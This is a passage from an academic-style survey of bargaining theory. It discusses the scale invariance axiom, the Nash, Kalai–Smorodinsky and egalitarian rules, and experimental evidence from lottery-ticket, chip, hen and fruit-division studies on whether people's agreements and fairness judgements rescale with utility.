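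Even this weaker axiom requires more than independence from the unit of currency. A court might divide estates of up to 1,000 euros equally and larger ones in proportion to the claims. If two creditors claim 1,000 and 3,000 euros from an estate of 1,000, each gets 500. If all three amounts are ten times as large, the creditors get 2,500 and 7,500, whereas the axiom requires 5,000 each. Yet the court's policy does not depend on the unit of currency. In cents, the threshold is 100,000, and each creditor of the small estate still gets 50,000 cents, or 500 euros. There may be other reasons to reject the threshold, but an argument about currency units does not provide one.

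### What Nash's axioms prove about real goods

Roemer also tested how much of Nash's theorem depends on reducing every problem to a set of utilities. *Welfarism and Axiomatic Bargaining Theory* (1990) describes a problem by the bargainers' utility functions, the available lotteries and the outcome if they disagree. It restates Nash's axioms for rules that can use all of this information. The restated axioms, including the one about rescaling, hardly restrict such rules.

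Two problems with the same set of feasible utilities can have different solutions. de Clippel gives an example in which two people divide four apples and four bananas. The first person's utility is half the number of fruits they get, and the second's is the square root of the number of apples times the number of bananas. If lotteries are allowed, the feasible set is the same as when two people whose utility equals dollars divide 4 dollars. A rule defined on feasible sets must pick (2, 2) in both problems, but the fruit problem is symmetric only in its utilities. Similarly, a feasible set that looks like a rescaled copy of another may come from an unrelated negotiation.

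Roemer expects that no small set of clear and appealing axioms will single out one rule once we admit richer information, according to *Justice for the symbolically inclined*, a Times Higher Education review of his book on distributive justice. For instance, a fair division of food may depend on whether the food is essential to nutrition or merely pleasant.

De Clippel is more optimistic. He defines rules directly on goods and on people's preferences over lotteries, so he needs no units of utility and no axiom about them. He then adds to Nash's other axioms a requirement that the agreement not depend on how people rank unavailable outcomes. For two people, this is enough to recover Nash's rule. A similar result holds for the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, but only if bargaining may involve several goods.

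The new requirement is easier to judge than a condition on sets of numbers, but it has consequences that an egalitarian would resist. Suppose the only possibilities are a prize for Ada, a prize for Ben, nothing for either, and lotteries over these. Among these options, each person prefers whichever gives them a higher chance of their own prize, so Nash's rule gives them equal chances, whether Ada's prize is a sandwich or a house. Anyone who thinks the size of the prize should affect the odds must hold that a fair decision requires more information than people's preferences over the available outcomes.

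### Different people in different problems

Rachmilevitch (2012), in *The Nash Bargaining Solution and Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, defends scale invariance while allowing utilities to be comparable. In this defence, each feasible set may belong to a different group of people, and its numbers already measure their gains on a common scale, such as willingness to pay. The equation $F(aX) = aF(X)$ then compares two groups whose members want the same things with different intensity, rather than describing a change of units.

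If two people divide a cake, an efficient rule that satisfies the axiom gives each a piece that does not depend on how intensely the other wants cake. Rachmilevitch sees this as a principle of justice, because it prevents people from taking advantage of a partner with a low willingness to pay. Since poor people often can't pay much for things they want badly, the principle has some appeal when intensity is measured in money. It is less attractive for the two patients, where intensity reflects pain.

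In a second interpretation, each person may lose their share after the bargain is over. Suppose Ada and Ben divide 100 dollars, and thieves will take Ada's money with probability one half. This halves her expected gain from every division. A scale-invariant rule that would split the money equally without the risk of theft still does so. The egalitarian rule gives her about 67 dollars, so that both expect to keep about 33, which makes Ben bear part of Ada's expected loss. Whether he should depends on whether we think bargainers owe each other insurance.

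If utilities within each group are comparable, equal gains, equal losses and the largest total are also sensible aims. These aims conflict, so Rachmilevitch (2011), in *Fairness in Bargaining and the Kalai-Smorodinsky Solution*, proposes guaranteeing each person at least the smaller of what the egalitarian and equal-loss rules would give them. For two people and convex sets, the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule is the only scale-invariant rule that provides this guarantee.

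To prove this, we rescale the problem so that the most each person could achieve is the same. Equal gains and equal losses then give the same outcome, which is also the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome. The guarantee requires the rule to select this outcome, and scale invariance extends the choice to every other rescaling of the problem. In the tariff problem, the three outcomes coincide at (0.618, 0.618) in the original units. After we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, the Kalai–Smorodinsky outcome of (6.18, 0.618) lies between equal gains at (0.99, 0.99) and equal losses at (9.16, 0.161).

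If we replace equal losses with the largest total and also require continuity, the same argument leads to Nash's rule instead, because Nash's outcome is the one that gives both equal gains and the largest total in some choice of units. If we guarantee each person only the smallest of the amounts they would get under equal gains, equal losses and the largest total, the continuous scale-invariant rules that remain are the robust ones. These lie between Nash's rule and the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, so we can justify robustness without referring to either rule.

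With three or more people, equal losses may be impossible. Suppose three people could achieve at most 10, 10 and 1, and the fractions of these maximums that they receive can sum to at most 1. Each would have to lose about 1.67, but the third person has only 1 to lose. Rachmilevitch concludes that no scale-invariant rule provides the guarantee for three or more people. That seems too strong, because the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does provide it when equal losses are feasible and the set is convex. If the rule gave someone less than either equal gains or equal losses would, some lottery over those two outcomes would be better for everyone than the rule's choice. Weak efficiency rules that out.

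### Rules between equal gains and equal shares

Scale invariance can be accepted in part. Homogeneity keeps the part that concerns multiplying everyone's utilities by a common factor. A second condition, pairwise ratio independence, applies to groups of three or more. It requires that if two people's utilities change by the same factor, the ratio of what they receive stay the same, however the others' utilities change.

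For three or more people and convex sets, we can combine these two conditions with anonymity, individual monotonicity, a gain for everyone, and contraction independence limited to problems in which people's achievable utilities stand in the same ratio. The rules that satisfy all six are exactly those of the form

$$F(X) = t\,(b_1^{\,p}, \dots, b_n^{\,p}),$$

where $t$ is as large as possible and $p$ is a single number, zero or greater. When $p = 0$, achievable utility makes no difference and the rule is egalitarian. When $p = 1$, it is the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule.

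Powers appear because comparisons between people must be consistent. Suppose three people could achieve utilities of 1, 2 and 4, and that a person who could achieve twice as much as another gets $k$ times as much. The third person then gets $k$ times as much as the second, who gets $k$ times as much as the first, so a person who could achieve four times as much must get $k^2$ times as much. The same reasoning applies to all other ratios, and together with monotonicity it leaves only powers. If $p = ½$, a person who could achieve four times as much as another gets twice as much.

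With only two people, no third person links the comparisons, so other formulas remain possible even if we also require continuity. For example, someone who could achieve $r \ge 1$ times as much as the other might receive $r + \ln r$ times as much.

In the original tariff problem, each side could achieve at most 1, so every rule in the family sets the tariff at 38.2 per cent. After we multiply the candidate's utility by 10, the rule with $p = ½$ gives the candidate $\sqrt{10}$ times as much as the Union. The outcome is about (2.90, 0.92). The tariff is 8.4 per cent, compared with 1 per cent under equal gains and 38.2 per cent under equal shares. Values of $p$ above 1 favour the side with more to gain even more than equal shares does. With $p = 2$, the tariff is about 90 per cent.

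These are also the rules that equalise $x_i/b_i^{\,p}$, which Nakamura suggested for people who are only partly responsible for their abilities. The axioms imply that a rule belongs to this family, but they do not determine $p$. Midpoint domination requires $p = 1$, because in problems like the workshop any other value gives someone less than their equal fraction of the most they could achieve. Full contraction independence requires $p = 0$. By Moulin's theorem, the only rule that satisfies both is Nash's, which is outside the family.

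No comparably simple axiom picks out $p = ½$. An arbitrator who wants such a compromise must choose the exponent by judgement. Unless $p$ is 1, the outcome also changes with the candidate's unit, so the arbitrator must know how one side's gains compare with the other's.

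## Experiments: do people's agreements rescale?

If bargainers follow a scale-invariant rule, doubling the value of each chip to one of them should not change how they divide the chips. Nydegger and Owen tested this along with Nash's other axioms in *Two-Person Bargaining* (1974). Thirty pairs of male students bargained face to face, ten pairs in each of three conditions. They got the money on offer only if they agreed how to divide it.

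The first ten pairs divided a dollar, and every pair split it evenly. The next ten did the same task, but one player could not take more than 60 cents. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule would give that player 37.5 cents, but every pair again split the dollar evenly, as contraction independence requires.

The last ten pairs divided 60 poker chips, worth 2 cents each to one player and 1 cent each to the other. Compared with dividing a dollar, this multiplies the first player's possible earnings by 1.2 and the second's by 0.6. If utility is proportional to money, every standard rule gives each player 30 chips, so the first earns 60 cents and the second 30. All ten pairs instead gave the first player 20 chips and the second 40, so that each earned 40 cents.

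Nydegger and Owen concluded that Nash's other axioms describe how people bargain and that scale invariance does not. But one simple rule, splitting the money equally, predicts all thirty agreements. The pairs in the second condition may have ignored the cap because it still allowed an equal split, not because they accept contraction independence in general.

### Bargaining over lottery tickets

The experiment measured money, but the axiom is about utility. Suppose the first player needs 40 cents for the bus and has no use for more. Twenty chips then give this player everything they want, and Nash's rule itself picks 20 chips for them and 40 for the other player. Probably not all ten pairs had such preferences, but a test of the axiom should not depend on guesses about how people value money.

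Roth and Malouf (1982), in *Scale Changes and Shared Information in Bargaining*, describe a method they introduced in 1979 to avoid this problem. Two players divide 100 lottery tickets, each of which gives its holder a 1 per cent chance of winning their own prize. A player who loses the lottery gets nothing, and both get nothing if they fail to agree.

We can set each player's utility at 0 for winning nothing and 1 for winning the prize. The utility of a lottery is the average of the utilities of its results, weighted by their probabilities, so 40 tickets are worth 0.4 for any prize and any attitude to risk. A cautious player might prefer 50 cents for certain to an even chance of a dollar, but the players never choose between certain amounts, so caution does not affect the value of a ticket. Changing the prizes therefore only rescales the players' utilities, and every standard rule gives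 each player 50 tickets.

In the 1979 experiment, players bargained anonymously through computer terminals. Each played four games against different opponents. Some players knew both prizes, while others knew only their own. The table shows how many more tickets player 1 received than player 2, on average.

| Prizes (player 1, player 2) | Limit on player 2's tickets | Both prizes known (11 pairs) | Only own prize known (8 pairs) |
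|---|---|---|---|
| $1, $1 | none | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| $1, $1 | 60 | 1.9 | −1.3 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | none | 34.6 | −2.5 |
| $1.25, $3.75 | 60 | 21.6 | 2.5 |

When players knew only their own prize, they divided the tickets almost equally in all four games, as scale invariance predicts. When they knew both prizes and the prizes were unequal, the player with the smaller prize got more tickets. Equal expected winnings would require a difference of 50 tickets. In the game without a limit, the average difference was 34.6 tickets, a split of roughly 67 to 33, so player 1 could expect about 84 cents and player 2 about $1.23.

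Neither attitudes to risk nor any rule that depends only on the feasible set, scale-invariant or not, can explain this result. Learning the other player's prize does not change the utilities that the two can reach, so such a rule must predict the same agreement with and without that knowledge. The egalitarian rule, for example, predicts 50 tickets each in both cases if it compares utilities in tickets, and 75 and 25 in both if it compares them in dollars.

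A defender of the axiom could answer that the players' utilities depended on more than their own tickets. A player who resents earning less than their opponent would value an agreement differently once they knew both prizes. Roth and Malouf defined utility by each player's own lottery. They argue that no result could contradict a theory of bargaining if we may revise people's utilities after seeing their agreements. This is a good reason to measure such resentment separately, before the bargaining starts, but it does not show that the players felt none. The experiment therefore shows that agreements do not rescale with the utility people get from their own prizes, but leaves open whether they rescale with utility in a broader sense.

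### Which comparisons matter

Players who know each other's prizes can make arguments that others cannot, such as "your prize is three times mine". Roth and Schoumaker (1982), in *Expectations and Reputations in Bargaining*, review a 1981 experiment by Roth, Malouf and J. Keith Murnighan that tested whether such arguments explain the effect. The prizes were stated in chips, whose value in money differed between players. Some players knew how many chips were in their opponent's prize but not what a chip was worth to the opponent. Those with fewer chips could have argued for more tickets on that basis, but players in this condition still tended to divide the tickets equally. Only players who also knew the value of the chips shifted towards equal expected money.

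Roth and Murnighan (1982), in *The Role of Information in Bargaining*, then studied whether it matters which player knows both prizes. One player's prize was 20 dollars and the other's was 5. The agreements depended mainly on whether the player with the smaller prize knew both amounts. Players disagreed more often when they were unsure what their opponent knew.

Roth and Schoumaker suggest that information about prizes changes what people expect their opponents to accept. If a bargainer has always received 80 per cent, and everyone knows it, demanding more than 20 per cent from that person is risky. In their experiment, bargainers with different expectations obtained different payoffs. Agreements that give both sides equal money may therefore persist partly because each side expects the other to insist on them.

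Roth and Malouf also questioned whether the players who knew only their own prize had followed a scale-invariant rule, since these players might have just split whatever they were bargaining over equally. The researchers tested this in a new experiment in which 46 pairs divided chips worth money. In some games, each player could get up to 100 chips. In others, player 1 could get up to 150 and player 2 up to 75, because each chip for player 2 meant two fewer for player 1. Both players could see this difference even if they did not know what the other's chips were worth. A scale-invariant rule that gives each player 50 chips in the first kind of game must give 75 to player 1 and 37.5 to player 2 in the second.

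Players who knew only the value of their own chips stayed close to 50 chips each in both kinds of game, with average differences of at most about seven chips instead of 37.5. The apparent success of scale invariance in 1979 therefore seems to have come from a habit of dividing tickets equally. When players knew that one side's chips were worth three times as much as the other's, most agreements again lay between an equal split of the chips and an equal split of the money.

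In two other games, however, few pairs wasted tickets for the sake of equality. In the first, player 1 could have up to 60 lottery tickets and player 2 up to 30, regardless of what the other got. The egalitarian rule gives each player 30 and wastes player 1's other 30. Only one of 19 pairs chose this, and 17 chose 60 and 30. In the second game, the players could divide 90 tickets, but player 2 could have at most 40. Ten of 19 pairs chose 50 and 40, and again only one chose the egalitarian outcome, 40 each. Roth and Malouf describe this behaviour as getting as close to equality as possible without waste. Nash's rule picks the same two outcomes, so these games are evidence against the egalitarian rule but not against Nash's.

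### Hens, eggs and tokens

A larger and more recent experiment produced much the same result as the one with poker chips. Navarro and Veszteg (2020), in *On the empirical validity of axioms in unstructured bargaining*, recruited 102 participants in Paris and 108 in Tokyo. In each of ten or twelve rounds, participants had five minutes to divide 150 virtual hens with a new anonymous partner. They earned money by selling the hens' eggs. While bargaining, they could chat freely and check on screen how much each of them would earn from any division.

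When all hens laid one egg and the players' positions were identical, 90 of 105 pairs agreed on 75 hens each. When one player's hens laid two eggs, a standard rule would still give each player 75 hens. The most common agreement instead gave 50 hens to the player with the better hens and 100 to the other, so each sold 100 eggs. Across all treatments, players received about 16 fewer hens for each additional egg their hens laid.

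These agreements do not match the egalitarian rule either. Without an agreement, each player would have had 30 hens, worth 60 to one and 30 to the other. Equal gains over these amounts would require 60 hens for the first player and 90 for the second. The players equalised their total earnings and largely ignored what they would have earned without a deal. In one treatment, a player could earn 180 by refusing to agree, yet more than half of the agreements gave somebody less than they would have earned without one, and the most common agreement gave each player 100. Players rarely accepted such losses when equal earnings would have meant giving up 62 per cent or more of their disagreement payoff.

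On average, the agreements were closest to the "deal-me-out" rule, which divides the money equally unless this would leave someone worse off than disagreement. In that case, that person gets their disagreement payoff and the other gets the rest. Navarro and Veszteg point out that this matters for economic models of wage bargaining. Under a scale-invariant rule, an economist can predict the wage without knowing how much each side values a unit of it. If people equalise payoffs instead, the prediction may change drastically.

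Navarro and Veszteg's players divided a fixed number of hens. In *Bargaining under liquidity constraints*, Duffy, Lebeau and Puzzello (2025) let a buyer and a seller decide both how much the seller would produce and how many tokens the buyer would pay. They compared Nash's rule with Kalai's proportional rule, which keeps the buyer's and seller's gains in a fixed ratio. In the first treatment, buyers had enough tokens to pay for the quantity that maximized the total gain. The two rules give the same outcome in that case, and the results implied equal bargaining power.

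In the other two treatments, buyers had too few tokens and could afford only a smaller quantity, at which one more unit would benefit the buyer more than it would cost the seller. At Nash's outcome, that unit would raise the buyer's gain by the same percentage as it lowered the seller's, so the buyer's gain must be larger. Kalai's rule with equal weights keeps the gains equal, and the agreements strongly supported it. This evidence about scale invariance is indirect, because the problems with too few tokens are not rescaled copies of the first.

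Duffy and colleagues tested Kalai's proportional rule, not the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule, although Steinerberger cites their experiment as evidence that people prefer something closer to the latter. They left out the Kalai–Smorodinsky rule because it responds to a shortage of tokens much as Nash's does, so their results probably count against it too. The appeal of splitting money equally also has limits. In a 2019 experiment by Galeotti and colleagues, which Duffy and colleagues mention, pairs chose from two or three fixed allocations, and many preferred an unequal allocation with the largest total to an equal one.

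### Judging a division from outside

Bargainers want money for themselves, so their agreements are poor evidence of what they think is fair. In *On Dividing Justly*, Yaari and Bar-Hillel (1984) asked people with nothing at stake which divisions were fair. Most were applicants to the Hebrew University, whose entrance examination ended with one extra question.

In the first question, Jones and Smith must share 12 grapefruit and 12 avocados, which they want only for a certain vitamin. Jones gets 100 milligrams from a grapefruit and none from an avocado. Smith gets 50 from either. A second group answered the same question with 20 milligrams for Smith instead of 50. This multiplies all of Smith's possible gains by 0.4, so a scale-invariant rule must divide the fruit the same way in both versions.

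Two other groups answered questions with the same numbers, but about tastes. Jones would pay up to a dollar a pound for grapefruit and never buys avocados. Smith would pay up to 50 cents a pound for either fruit in the first version, and up to 20 cents in the second. The table gives the percentage of people who chose each division. A dash means the division was not on the list.

| Grapefruit for Jones | Needs, Smith 50 | Needs, Smith 20 | Tastes, Smith 50 | Tastes, Smith 20 |
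|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 3 | 35 | 47 |
| 9 | 8 | – | 24 | – |
| 8 | 82 | 7 | 28 | 28 |
| 6 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 7 |
| 4 | – | 82 | – | 6 |
| 6, plus 6 avocados | 8 | 4 | 9 | 12 |
| *Number of people* | *163* | *146* | *122* | *102* |

In the first question about needs, 82 per cent of respondents gave Jones eight grapefruit and Smith everything else, so that each got 800 milligrams of the vitamin. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule also picks this division, because each could get at most 1,200. When Smith absorbed less of the vitamin, the rule's choice stayed the same, but 82 per cent clearly rejected scale invariance by giving Jones only four grapefruit, which again equalised the vitamin, now at 400 milligrams each.

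Support for equality fell when it required giving Smith more of the fruit. In a third version, Smith absorbed only 9.1 milligrams of the vitamin from each fruit, so giving both people equal amounts of it would leave Jones with two grapefruit. Only 38 per cent of 52 people chose this division.

In the questions about tastes, hardly anyone compensated Smith. When Smith's willingness to pay fell from 50 to 20 cents, only 6 per cent chose the division that equalised satisfaction. The share who chose the Kalai–Smorodinsky division stayed at 28 per cent, and more people gave Jones all the grapefruit, the division Nash's rule recommends in both versions. Ordinary utilitarianism also recommends it, so those answers do not show that people accept scale invariance. The answers do fit Dworkin's view that people are responsible for their own tastes, which Xu and Yoshihara used to defend the axiom.

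A question about beliefs gave a third pattern. It used the same numbers as the first question, but they were now the amounts of the vitamin that Jones and Smith each thought the fruit contained. About half of 145 people equalised the amounts the two believed they were getting, and a third gave each of them half of every fruit.

Yaari and Bar-Hillel also changed the goods while keeping both the needs and the feasible set of benefits from the first question. Each fruit now contained a different vitamin. Smith needed only the one in avocados, while Jones needed the one in grapefruit, plus half as much of the avocado vitamin to absorb it. Only 37 per cent of 110 people chose equal benefits, compared with 82 per cent in the first question. Another 38 per cent gave Jones the full 1,200 and Smith 600. People's judgements therefore conflict with the premise that a rule should depend only on the feasible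 utilities, which underlies both the egalitarian rule and Nash's.

### Why behaviour does not settle what is fair

These experiments are strong evidence against Nash's rule as a prediction of agreements, at least when people know what an agreement is worth to each side in money. They are weaker evidence against it as a recommendation to an arbitrator. Nydegger and Owen wrote that how people behave in an experiment does not undermine the logic of an axiom. If it did, we would also have to stop requiring that a fair agreement leave nobody worse off than disagreement, since many of Navarro and Veszteg's participants accepted less than they would have received by disagreeing.

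Considered judgements are more relevant, and Yaari and Bar-Hillel argue that a theory of justice must be tested against them. They follow Rawls's idea of reflective equilibrium, in which we revise principles that lead to unacceptable conclusions, but may keep a good principle and give up a judgement that conflicts with it. Anyone who applies scale invariance to medical needs therefore has to explain why the 82 per cent of people who compensated Smith were wrong.

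Nash's own argument for the axiom does not require that position. He held that the unit of utility is arbitrary, whereas milligrams of a vitamin are a common unit for Jones and Smith, as money is for two people dividing chips. A change in how well Smith absorbs the vitamin is a real change in what Smith can gain. Of these experiments, the one in 1981 came closest to using an arbitrary unit. Some players knew how many chips were in their opponent's prize but not what the chips were worth, and they ignored the number of chips, as Nash's argument implies they should.
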